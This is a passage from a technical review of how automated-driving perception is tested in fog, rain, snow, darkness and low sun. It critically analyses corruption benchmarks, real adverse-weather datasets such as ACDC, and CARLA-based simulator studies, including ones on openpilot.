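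Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the method to detectors. One of their three test sets, Cityscapes-C, consists of damaged street scenes. The recipe has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression. Each comes in five severities, so a model runs on 75 versions of the test set. If P(c, s) is the average precision under corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

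mPC = (1/15) × Σ_c [(1/5) × Σ_s P(c, s)]

and the relative performance under corruption is

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Developers are not allowed to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark measures how a model performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. Four other corruptions are available for tuning.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell to about a third of its clean score on Cityscapes (from 36.4 to 12.2) and to half on COCO, a set of everyday photographs (from 36.3 to 18.2). The street scenes in Cityscapes contain many small objects, which may explain the larger drop.

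The relative score can also improve when the loss barely changes. Faster R-CNN with a larger image-processing network scored 41.3 on clean COCO images and 23.4 on damaged ones. It lost 17.9 points, compared with 18.1 for the smaller version, but its relative score was 57% rather than 50% because its clean score was higher.

Because mPC averages over 15 corruptions, it is a poor measure of performance in bad weather. Only snow, frost, fog and brightness belong to the weather group, so the other 11 make up almost three-quarters of the average. If a detector's score in fog drops by 30 points, its mPC falls by only two.

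The weather effects are also crude. The standard fog corruption adds a random cloudy pattern to the image regardless of distance, so at the middle severity every object keeps about 29% of its contrast. In the fog equation, with the β of 0.02 used earlier, an object keeps 82% of its contrast at 10 m, 29% at 63 m and 5% at 150 m. The standard corruption therefore obscures a nearby pedestrian too much and a distant one too little. The brightness corruption makes the image lighter, so it is closer to overexposure than to night. The severity levels don't correspond to physical quantities such as visibility in metres or rain in millimetres per hour.

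### RoboBEV

RoboBEV, by Xie and colleagues, is a driving benchmark for models that combine several camera views into a map. It covers 33 models, three of which also use lidar, and contains 866,736 images made from nuScenes, a large driving dataset. Its eight corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and lost frames, each at three severities.

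The benchmark reports two measures for each corruption, both based on the nuScenes detection score (NDS). The resilience rate is the share of the clean score that a model keeps:

RR = (NDS₁ + NDS₂ + NDS₃) / (3 × NDS_clean)

The corruption error compares a model's shortfall from a perfect score with that of a reference model, DETR3D:

CE = Σ(1 − NDS) / Σ(1 − NDS of DETR3D)

Under artificial snow, DETR3D has an average score of 0.191, and a version of PETR, another detector, has an average score of 0.263. PETR's corruption error is the amount by which its score falls short of 1, divided by the same amount for DETR3D, the reference model. This gives 0.737/0.809, or 91%. A value below 100% means that a model does better than the reference.

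These measures can make the same result look very different. In artificial darkness, the smallest version of BEVDet keeps only 12% of its clean score, which makes it almost useless, but its corruption error of 132% looks like a moderate disadvantage. The reference model also scores low in the dark, so even a complete failure would have a corruption error of at most about 139%.

Detectors that estimate a distance for every pixel before building the map were often more fragile. They kept 12% to 58% of their scores in darkness, compared with 43% to 66% for detectors that skip this step. Xie and colleagues attribute this to errors in the distance estimates, which were largest in darkness and snow. But most of the distance-estimating detectors also used much smaller images, typically 704 × 256 pixels instead of around 1600 × 900, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

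Adding lidar helped, but darkened camera images could still make results slightly worse than with lidar alone. BEVFusion scored 0.714 with lidar and clean images, 0.693 with lidar alone, and 0.679 with lidar and darkened images.

Xie and colleagues also checked whether their artificial images resemble real ones by comparing histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. They found similar trends in artificial and real bad conditions. This is weak evidence, because their own results suggest that images with similar histograms can differ greatly in difficulty. Motion blur hardly changed the histogram but caused large losses, while fog and brightness changed it clearly and caused the smallest losses.

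In the other check, which used real recordings, Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, a single-camera detector, on daytime or dry images from nuScenes, with and without added artificial corruptions. They then tested it on images taken at night or in rain.

| Training images | Test images | Score | Score with corruptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| Day | Night | 0.085 | 0.125 |
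| Dry | Dry | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.320 | 0.330 |

The detector lost 78% of its score at night and 17% in rain. Training on artificially corrupted images raised the night score by 46%, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence that these images are valid. However, the training recovered only 13% of the score lost at night and 15% of that lost in rain. Varied training images can also help without being realistic, so an improvement does not show that the corruption resembles night.

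Part of the night loss may come from the scoring. nuScenes assigns the maximum error of 1 to any class that the detector barely finds or that is absent from the test images. The average error in object size rose from 0.26 by day to 0.64 at night, as would happen if about half of the ten classes received the maximum. The drop therefore reflects the mix of objects on the road as well as the darkness.

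Training on corruptions has a much larger effect on the benchmark itself. DETR3D's score under artificial snow doubled from 0.191 to 0.383, and its score in artificial darkness rose from 0.279 to 0.362. A developer who ignored the rule against such training could report a large gain in robustness, but the FCOS3D results suggest that the gain would be much smaller on a real road at night.

### Adding damage during a drive

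Most corruption tests use fixed images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, also corrupted the camera image while a simulated car was driving. They found 38 kinds of corruption in earlier research and kept 32. They rejected corruptions that made a valid driving decision impossible, such as turning the image upside down. They also rejected one kind of blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames.

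They set the intensities by eye, strengthening each effect until they could no longer understand the scene. They used the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five steps. The maximum therefore depends on human vision and does not indicate how often such damage occurs.

The component test used SegFormer, a segmentation network, on computer-generated street scenes. The driving test used DAVE-2, a network that converts a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. For each effect, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five intensities in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, for a total of 50 drives per simulator. The table shows some of the average results.

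| Added effect | Segmentation IoU | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Snow barely affected segmentation but caused 35 of the 50 Udacity drives to fail, all by leaving the road. Impulse noise had the opposite pattern, harming segmentation much more than driving. Across the 31 effects with results for both tasks, the correlation between the segmentation score and the share of completed drives was 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. Segmentation results are therefore almost no help in predicting which effects are dangerous for the driving network.

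SegFormer did not steer the car, so this does not show that segmentation errors are harmless to a car that relies on segmentation. The two networks also had different tasks and training images. Even the two driving tests, which used the same network design, agreed only weakly (correlation 0.30). Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest the difference comes from how the simulators model the car's motion. A list of the most harmful effects therefore applies only to the system and simulator used to produce it, and a developer needs to repeat the test on the complete system.

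Training on the damaged images improved results in simulated weather that was not in the training data. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog. DAVE-2 completed 57% of its drives in fog, up from 14%, but it steered less smoothly in most conditions.

The largest reported gain is from 5% to 85%, under a dark, overcast sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint. The same table lists seven failures before the extra training, and all its other percentages match a total of 14 drives, which would make the first figure 50%.

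### Recording real bad weather

Sets of real images with precise labels are much smaller than sets of artificial images. Sakaridis and colleagues compared their dataset, ACDC, with earlier segmentation datasets. The table gives the number of labelled images in each.

| Dataset | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
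| Nighttime Driving | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 |
| WildDash | 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, looks like the main alternative. However, its annotators labelled bad-weather images in the same way as clear ones, and Sakaridis and colleagues describe the resulting errors as severe. Images of difficult conditions are scarce mainly in the segmentation set, where every pixel has a label. Night scenes make up 3% of that set, compared with about 40% of the images for object detection.

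The ACDC team drove for several days in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. Each recording contains only one adverse condition, so the fog drives took place by day and without rain or snow. The team kept only the parts where the condition was intense, so the test is demanding and its average score does not represent performance on a typical rainy day.

Software paired the clear and bad-weather views by matching the two GPS tracks as a whole, because choosing the nearest point can pick the wrong part of the drive where a route crosses itself. Selected images from one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. The training, validation and test images come from separate areas, so a model gains no advantage from learning a particular street. Half of the images are for testing, and their labels are not public.

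Annotators need the clear view to label the darkest or foggiest regions. Without it, they would have to leave those regions blank, and the test would omit the places where a model is most likely to fail. A parked car that has since driven away does not appear in the clear view, so annotators rely more on the original video for objects that can move.

The dataset's first results showed that methods developed on artificial images can fail on real weather. Several techniques could adapt a model to new conditions without new labels, but researchers had mostly tested them by adapting models from computer-generated street images to real ones. When used to adapt a model from German streets in clear weather to ACDC, three of these techniques (AdaptSegNet, ADVENT and CRST) reduced its mIoU from 38.0% to about 33%. Another, FDA, raised it to 45.7%.

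### Place, traffic, season and sun

The score of 38.0% reflects changes in location and camera as well as weather. The model was trained on Cityscapes, which contains mainly German cities, while ACDC uses Swiss roads and a different camera. To isolate the effect of weather, a tester would also need the model's score on the clear ACDC views, but the 2021 release has labels only for the bad-weather images.

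Even two drives along the same route differ in more than weather and traffic. Images taken in snow also show bare trees, thick clothing and fewer cyclists, while the matching clear drive may have been recorded in another season. A tester can reduce the influence of these differences, which labels cannot remove, by comparing scores for classes that stay in place, such as road and building.

ACDC's four conditions do not include low sun. Sakaridis and colleagues define normal conditions as daytime with clear weather, so a street in blinding evening sun could count as normal.

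Images with the sun straight ahead are also rare. Suppose the sun is between 5° and 10° above the horizon for a tenth of daytime driving, the sky is clear half the time, and the car's direction is within 10° of the sun's in 5.6% of cases. Multiplying these gives 0.28%, or 28 images in 10,000. A tester who wants images of a particular junction with the sun at 6° has a few minutes to record them on suitable days, and only if the road points the right way.

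Existing recordings may still contain useful examples. If the files include the time, position and direction of travel, the tester can use the formulas for the sun's position to sort the images by sun angle, and then only has to remove cloudy images and those where a building blocks the sun. This is much cheaper than new drives, but existing recordings cannot provide the same traffic at several sun angles.

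### Detectors trained in clear daylight

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. The table shows average precision in clear weather, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the percentage lost in each condition.

| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
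|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector, but the size of the loss depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. The score is the average of four classes, and the night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m lost 78% of its score for buses and 91% for trucks, compared with 22% for cars and 35% for people. With only cars and people in the average, its loss falls from 54% to 27%.

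The apparent lack of any loss in fog has a similar cause. YOLO11m's score for people fell by 10%, but its score for buses rose by 11%, based on just 23 buses. Some detectors scored slightly higher overall in fog than in clear weather, but the published formula sets any improvement to zero, so the table lists them as having no loss. Fog is unlikely to have improved detection. The clear images are American and the foggy ones Swiss, and the Swiss scenes may have been easier. If so, the reported losses in the other conditions may also be too low.

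The rain figures warrant extra caution because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy test images from ACDC, while the original dataset has 1,000 rainy images, half of them without public labels. They do not explain the difference. Their counts for fog, snow and night are all close to 500, as expected.

DETR's result is weak evidence against its design, because the model may have needed different training. All five detectors used the same learning rate and number of training rounds, and DETR scored less than half as much as most of the others even in clear weather.

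The study also measured calibration, which is how well a detector's confidence matches the share of its boxes that are correct. The three YOLO detectors had calibration errors below 0.03 in every condition and were slightly better calibrated at night than in clear weather. DETR's error rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Calibration measures only the boxes a detector produces, so a well-calibrated detector can still be unsafe at night. YOLO11m found just 17% of the buses at night, and the ones it missed did not affect its calibration.

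### Whether artificial damage predicts real failures

Michaelis and colleagues claimed in 2019 that better results on their artificial corruptions correlated with better results under natural distortions. They tested this on real rain, snow and night images from BDD100K. For fog they used Foggy Cityscapes, which consists of clear photographs with synthetic fog added, so that test compared two artificial effects.

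Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They measured the mIoU of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at the middle severity, then tested the same models on ACDC. If the synthetic corruptions are a good guide to real conditions, models that score high on one set should also score high on the other.

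Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. The paper lists 26 combinations of model design and image-processing network for Cityscapes. The last column gives a rough 95% range for each correlation, treating these combinations as independent.

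| Artificial corruption | Real images | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The average and the snow corruption are clearly related to real performance. For fog and night, the data are consistent with no relationship. The true ranges are probably wider, because many of the models are different sizes of the same design. The paper does not pair any corruption with real rain.

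The weak results for fog and night are unsurprising because those two corruptions barely resemble the real conditions. It is harder to explain why artificial frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does. This suggests that a corruption can be a useful general test of a model even if it doesn't resemble the weather it is named after. The high figure for snow therefore doesn't show that the artificial snow is realistic, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a human observer.

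The correlations also don't measure how much lower a model scores in real bad weather than in artificial weather. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 in artificial snow and 30, 20 and 10 in real snow. The correlation is 1, and the best model in artificial snow is also the best in real snow. But a developer who needs a score of at least 50 would approve two models based on the artificial test, and both would score below 50 in real snow.

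Other studies suggest that the sizes do differ. In RoboBEV, 17 of the 22 camera-only detectors with published results for each corruption lost more in artificial snow than in artificial darkness. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, all five detectors lost more than twice as much at night as in real snow. The models and tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who used RoboBEV to decide which condition needed the most work might choose snow when night was the bigger problem.

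Part of the correlation may arise simply because better models tend to score higher on everything. Agnihotri and colleagues compared the scores themselves, not how far each model's score dropped from its score on clean images. Their models range from U-Net (2015) to recent transformer-based networks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, found that transformer-based segmentation models cope much better with corruptions than older convolutional ones. This difference between old and new designs could produce a strong correlation even if the corruptions could not separate two modern models. The paper reporting the correlation doesn't compare how well corrupted and clean scores predict performance on ACDC, which would be needed to show that the corruptions add information.

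Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a "reliable proxy" for real conditions, and that researchers do not need to collect images of those conditions. Elsewhere they limit the claim to "relative analysis" and say the method is not reliable for every type of corruption. The limited claim fits their data. The average over many corruptions is a reasonable way to discard clearly weak models early, or to check that a software update has not made a model more fragile. It does not justify skipping real tests in fog or at night, where the correlations are weakest, and it provides no evidence about low sun, which neither set of images represents.

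*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the claim that artificial corruptions can substitute for real changes. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, but it tested the detectors only on artificial corruptions. The evidence for the claim therefore comes from segmentation, and a developer of a pedestrian detector cannot assume the same correlations apply.

ACDC's paired images would allow a more direct test. A researcher could add artificial snow to the clear view of a street, run a model on it, and compare the model's results with those on the real snowy view. The place and camera would be the same, so the comparison would show how much accuracy each model loses as well as how the models rank. Someone would first have to label the clear views. The traffic and the camera's position relative to the windscreen would still differ between views. A similar test for low sun would need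 paired recordings of the same street, one with the sun high and one with it straight ahead.

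## Tests in driving simulators: varying sun angle, weather and time of day

A driving simulator can show the same scene under different sun angles, which is hard to record outdoors. A tester builds a junction once, saves the movements of the traffic and a pedestrian, and renders the same approach with the sun at 60° and then at 6°. The camera, its path and the labels stay the same, so only the light can explain a difference in the detector's results. The comparison is less clean in a closed-loop test, because a car that detects the pedestrian late also brakes late, and the camera's views then differ between the two runs.

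### CARLA's controls

CARLA has 14 settings for weather and light. Two set the sun's altitude above the horizon and its azimuth, both in degrees. The others control cloud, rain, puddles, the wetness of surfaces, wind, dust, three properties of fog, and three properties of the scattering that colours the sky. Because rain, puddles and wetness are separate settings, a tester can render a wet road after the rain has stopped, but could also render heavy rain on a dry road by mistake.

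Many of these settings are percentages, not physical quantities. In CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h*, for example, cloudiness runs from 0 to 100. A fog density of 50% does not specify the visibility in metres, but a tester can estimate the visibility with the fog equation. If a black panel 50 m away looks half as bright as the fog behind it, the visibility is about 216 m.

Simulators set the sun's position with physical angles, but those angles can be impossible at the simulated location. CARLA's default sun altitude is 75°, which the sun never reaches at latitudes above about 38° north. Some other simulators can calculate the sun's position from place, date and time, including one from MathWorks and the driving game BeamNG (*Sky, Atmosphere, and Night Sky*). MathWorks measures azimuth from the south, while many maps and solar tables measure it from the north, so copying an angle without converting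 it can put the sun behind the car instead of in front.

Changing one setting can also change other things in the picture. CARLA controls the lights of other vehicles using thresholds at a fog density of 20%, a rain setting of 80% and sun altitudes of 15° and 35°. In the version built on the Unreal 5 game engine, street lamps come on when the sun drops to 0.8°, according to the 2026 weather source file, *Weather.cpp*. Two runs with the sun at 16° and 14° may therefore differ in their headlamps as well as their sunlight.

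The developers' comments in that file describe several faults they corrected. One formula for dimming a low sun applied the effect of slanting light twice, which left the ground with 0.3% of its midday light when the sun was at 3°. Applying it once, as the sine of 3°, would leave about 5%. The saved sky settings multiplied indirect sunlight by 0.3 and indirect skylight by 5, which flattened the shadows. One town also had a different value for the sun. The sun's light dropped from 100,000 lux at 1° above the horizon to 5 lux at half a degree below it, so dusk changed abruptly to night.

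According to another comment, the sun and fog in the Unreal 5 version stay as the map's author saved them, whatever weather the tester requests, unless CARLA explicitly updates the sky. The tester therefore can't tell what light the detector received from a log of the requested settings alone. The tester also needs to record the simulator version and the map, and to look at the images.

### Grids, random samples and searches

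The simplest plan is a full grid, which tests every combination of settings. Suppose a tester wants to vary the sun's altitude in steps of 5° from the horizon to overhead (19 values), its azimuth in steps of 10° (36 values), and cloud, fog, rain and wetness over five levels each. For one street and one pattern of traffic, the grid would need 19 × 36 × 5⁴, or 427,500 runs, which would take 99 days at 20 seconds each.

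Testing three levels of each of the six settings would take only 3⁶, or 729, runs, but the sun would then appear in just three compass directions, 120° apart. The chance that one of them is within 10° of the road's direction is one in six, so a coarse grid can include hundreds of runs without any glare.

Changing one factor at a time takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. Six settings with three levels each need one baseline run and 12 others. This works if the factors act independently, but glare depends on the sun's azimuth and altitude together. If the baseline sun is high and to one side of the road, changing only the azimuth leaves it high, and changing only the altitude leaves it to the side, so no run puts a low sun in front of the camera.

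Random sampling picks new values for all the settings in each run. If a fraction p of the possible combinations causes failures, n runs find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, about 300 runs give a 95% chance, however many settings the tester varies. The runs also cover 300 different sun altitudes instead of three. If the tester samples settings as often as they occur on real roads and the simulator is accurate, the share of runs that fail estimates how often the system would fail on those roads.

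If a tester samples conditions only as often as they occur in real driving, rare ones take many runs to appear. By the earlier estimate, the sun is low and straight ahead in 0.28% of daytime driving, so it would take about 1,070 random runs to have a 95% chance of even one example. The tester can instead sample low sun more often than it occurs and give each of those runs less weight in the average.

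The third alternative is to search for failures by optimisation. The tester first defines a safety margin, such as the distance at which the detector recognises a sign minus the distance the car needs to stop, and counts a negative margin as a failure. The program runs a few random settings, then chooses new ones close to those with the smallest margins or in regions it has not yet tried. If lowering the sun from 40° to 20° cuts the margin from 14 m to 5 m, the next run might try 10°.

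Such a search can find a failure in far fewer runs than random sampling, but it doesn't show how common the failure is, because it is designed to avoid easy conditions. It will also seek out failures caused by faults in the simulator. If a sign's texture flickers when the sun is at 1°, the search may repeatedly return failures caused by the flicker instead of a problem that exists outdoors.

### A stop sign in fog and darkness

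*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports tests across a full grid of conditions in CARLA. A car drives at 30 mph along a straight road towards a stop sign. The study uses five detectors to find the sign: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All were trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, not on CARLA images.

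The pass criterion is the distance the car needs to stop. With speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and friction f between tyres and road, the stopping distance in metres is

sd = s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f)

At 30 mph (48.29 km/h), the car travels 13.4 m during a reaction time of 1 second. Braking adds 12.4 m on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, for a total stopping distance of 25.84 m. On wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, braking adds 37.3 m, for a total of 50.72 m. To pass the test, the average confidence of the five detectors must reach 0.75 before the car comes within stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level.

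Vassilev and colleagues applied a limit of 25.55 m to every simulated run, including those in rain. A run in rain therefore passes if the detectors recognise the sign at 30 m, although by the paper's formula a car on the wet road would need another 20 m to stop. The averaging is strict, however, because confidences below 0.20 count as zero. If four of the five detectors are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the run fails, even though a car using any one of the four might have stopped in time.

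The first experiment tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun azimuth and sun altitude, with the sign either unobstructed or obstructed to one of three degrees, for 972 runs (3⁵ × 4). A second experiment added 1,056 runs with more extreme weather and other obstructions. Testing every combination ruled out finer steps or more factors, and the team names random sampling and guided search as ways to avoid this limit in future.

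Fog density and sun altitude affected detection most. The team shows this mainly with YOLOv8, whose confidence fell at every level of obstruction as the fog setting rose from 0% to 67%. Its scores varied most in the thickest fog with the sun at its lowest. The team found similar trends for the other detectors. The paper doesn't give the number of failed runs, so it is hard to tell how much worse fog was than rain.

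The individual runs it describes suggest that obstruction mattered more than weather. The table shows those with an ordinary sign.

| Conditions | Partly hidden by | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Confidence reaches 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Ambulance | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rainy night | Ambulance | About 0 | About 12.55 m |
| Rainy day | Ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog | Ambulance | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
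| Sun at 10°, full cloud, heaviest rain, fog | Tree | 0.70 | 19.55 m, then lost until about 8 m |

When the sign was behind the ambulance, it was recognised far too late even on a clear day, and bad weather shortened the recognition distance by only about another 1 to 2.5 m. The run with the tree had the worst weather of the five and came closest to passing at the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so they don't show the average effect of weather, but they are only weak evidence that weather caused the failures.

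The team also drove a real car toward the sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m, fell to about 0.15 at 10 m, and recovered at 7 m. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. Sudden drops in confidence therefore occur outdoors too. The team did not test a change in sun or weather in either run, so the study has no real-world results to compare with the simulated ones for fog and darkness.

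### A sun below the horizon

"Low sun" in the NIST results mostly means night. The first experiment used sun altitudes of −10°, 23° and 57°. At −10° the sun is below the horizon, and the paper describes this condition as night. No test in that experiment placed the sun between the horizon and 23°, where it can shine into the camera.

In the second experiment, the paper describes the same sun altitude, −10°, as severe sun glare, with the sun directly in front of the car. A real sun at −10° is below the horizon and can't be seen. A road receives only about 3 lux when the sun is at −6°, and much less at −10°. In CARLA's 2026 code, the sun's light at −10° is 0.01% of its value at 1°, the street lamps are on, and the sky still has some twilight glow.

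The NIST team may have used an older version, which could have drawn the sky differently. The paper describes the image as dusk-like, with a bright sun ahead, so the renderer may have left a bright patch above the horizon. If it did, the image combines the darkness of night with a light source that no real street has at that hour. Otherwise the image shows dusk, and it does not test glare in either case.

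The published scores do not show an effect of the supposed glare either. The detectors' average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 both in the "glare" run and in a run with the same kind of sign and the sun at 75°. The team had altered the sign in both runs, which probably accounts for most of the difficulty. None of the runs the paper describes in detail combines an ordinary sign, a clear sky and a low sun in front of the car.

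In CARLA, the glow around a visible sun comes from bloom, an effect that spreads bright areas of the picture. Each simulated colour camera has its own setting for bloom strength. Bloom is much simpler than the scattering by lens and windscreen described earlier. Testers who report glare results should therefore give the bloom setting along with the sun's angles.

### The sun around openpilot

In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) varied the sun's position in finer steps. They tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. They switched off its radar functions and fed it images from CARLA, so it had to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from those images alone.

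Beck and colleagues ran openpilot with the CARLA simulator in three ways. In the first, a real Toyota RAV4 stood on rollers with its steering connected, and its measured wheel speed and steering angle moved the simulated car. In the second, CARLA's physics replaced the Toyota. In the third, the simulated car followed a fixed, prerecorded path, and the team logged only openpilot's estimates. This last method can run faster than real time.

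In the stopping test, the car starts 125 m from a stationary vehicle and accelerates towards it to 30 mph. The key measure is the estimated distance divided by the true distance. A ratio of 1.2 at 50 m means openpilot places the vehicle at 60 m, so the car is likely to brake late. Across 45 runs with the real car, the average ratio correlated with the shortest time to collision at −0.89.

The ratios from the replayed path predicted the real car's behaviour almost as well, with a correlation of −0.90 across nine combinations of light, weather and vehicle ahead. But openpilot overestimated the distance to a black saloon more than to an ambulance, so part of this correlation comes from the choice of vehicle. CARLA's physics predicted the real car's behaviour less well. Many runs with the Toyota ended in a collision or near-collision, while runs with the fully simulated car showed little sign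 of danger.

The sun sweep consists of 333 replays of one approach to the black saloon, with sun altitudes from 0° to 90° and azimuths covering the full circle. Only a sun directly ahead lowered the ratio considerably. The largest overestimates occurred with the sun behind the car and to the right. Beck and colleagues attribute them to the shadows of pillars beside the road.

The results with the Toyota matched the first result. With the sun at 10° above the stopped vehicle, openpilot had the longest time to collision of any condition, for both the saloon and the ambulance. But when the Toyota followed a moving vehicle, the same glare made it stray further from the lane centre and from its target distance of 22 m.

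Beck and colleagues could not explain why openpilot stopped more safely in glare. The vehicle may have stood out as a sharp dark outline against the bright sky. A real windscreen would scatter sunlight over that outline and weaken it, so the benefit may not exist outside the simulator. The shadow result depends less on the camera, but it comes from one street with one row of pillars, and another sun angle could be the worst on a different street. Testing only glare would still have missed the most dangerous lighting in this scene.

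A second sweep used 95 replays in CARLA's heaviest rain, with the ambulance ahead and the fog setting ranging from 5% to 100%. Fog made little difference up to about 40%, but above that the ratio worsened steadily. Using the relationship found with the Toyota, the team estimated that crashes would become likely above 60% fog. They did not drive the Toyota at those fog levels, and they did not state what the percentages correspond to in metres of visibility.

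### Gradual changes in SHIFT

Most tests compare fixed conditions, but light and weather also change during a drive. *SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, presents a dataset generated in CARLA that includes such changes. It has 4,250 sequences in fixed conditions and 600 in which conditions change gradually from clear daylight to night, rain, fog or overcast, and back. Of the 600, 500 last 20 seconds, 80 last 200 seconds and 20 last about 33 minutes.

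The simulated changes are much faster than real ones. In SHIFT, time of day ranges from a sun altitude of 60° down to −5°. If a sequence covers that whole range by its midpoint, the sun moves 6.5° per second in the shortest sequences and 0.065° per second in the longest. The real sun's altitude changes by at most 15° per hour, so even the longest sequences run about 16 times too fast. Conditions in them change at a rate closer to that of a passing cloud or an approaching fog bank than to that of a sunset.

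For the fixed conditions, Sun and colleagues trained models for several tasks on clear daytime images only. The table shows three of them.

| Condition | Segmentation (mIoU, %) | Detection (average precision, %) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 | 9.6 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 | 8.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 | 10.3 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 | 19.7 |
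| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 | 27.9 |

Night was the worst condition for all three tasks, but the order of the others depended on the task, so a developer cannot use one task's results to decide which weather to test for another. Fog lowered the detector's score by 55% and rain by 12%, while the segmentation model's score fell more in rain (35%) than in fog (25%). Dawn and dusk doubled the depth error, but fog and rain raised it only slightly.

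Sun and colleagues trained and tested models on BDD100K in the same way to check whether these trends hold in real images, and found a compatible ranking of methods and a similar pattern of losses. However, the size of the effect can differ greatly. In SHIFT's rain, the calibration error of an ordinary segmentation model rose from 3.3% to 64.3%. In real rain it was 7.7%, slightly lower than the 9.6% in clear weather. The two datasets were closer at night, with errors of 64.7% in SHIFT and 48.6% in BDD100K. Someone relying on SHIFT alone would expect the model's confidence to be almost useless in rain, which the real images do not support.

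The gradual sequences are most useful for testing models that adapt while driving. Sun and colleagues let a segmentation model update itself on every frame as day turned to night. The model improved at night, but when daylight returned it performed worse than it had before the drive and did not recover. A test that ended at night would not have shown this decline. In the shortest sequences, the learning rate that improved nighttime performance the most also reduced daytime performance the most.

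### Recorded footage in VISTA

The VISTA simulator uses real recordings instead of a modelled town. It reprojects recorded frames to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position, so a driving policy (a network that turns images into steering and throttle) can leave the recorded path and still receive plausible images. The textures, traffic and light are real, so VISTA avoids the errors in CARLA's sun and sky.

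Reprojection also cannot change the light. It moves the camera but leaves the sun, shadows and puddles where they were, and it cannot recover detail from pixels saturated by glare. To compare day with night, a tester needs footage from both, usually with different traffic and often on different roads. A lens flare or a raindrop on the windscreen should keep its place in front of the lens, but reprojection shifts it along with the street.

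Mallak and Maalouf used VISTA to study the five factors mentioned earlier. Each test drive lasts 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or less than seven seconds, and counts as a success if the policy finishes without leaving the lane, colliding or otherwise ending the run early. Success fell by an average of 31% from day to night and 7% in moderate rain, relative to each policy's success in its training conditions. Moving from country roads to a city also lowered success by about 31%, and replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%.

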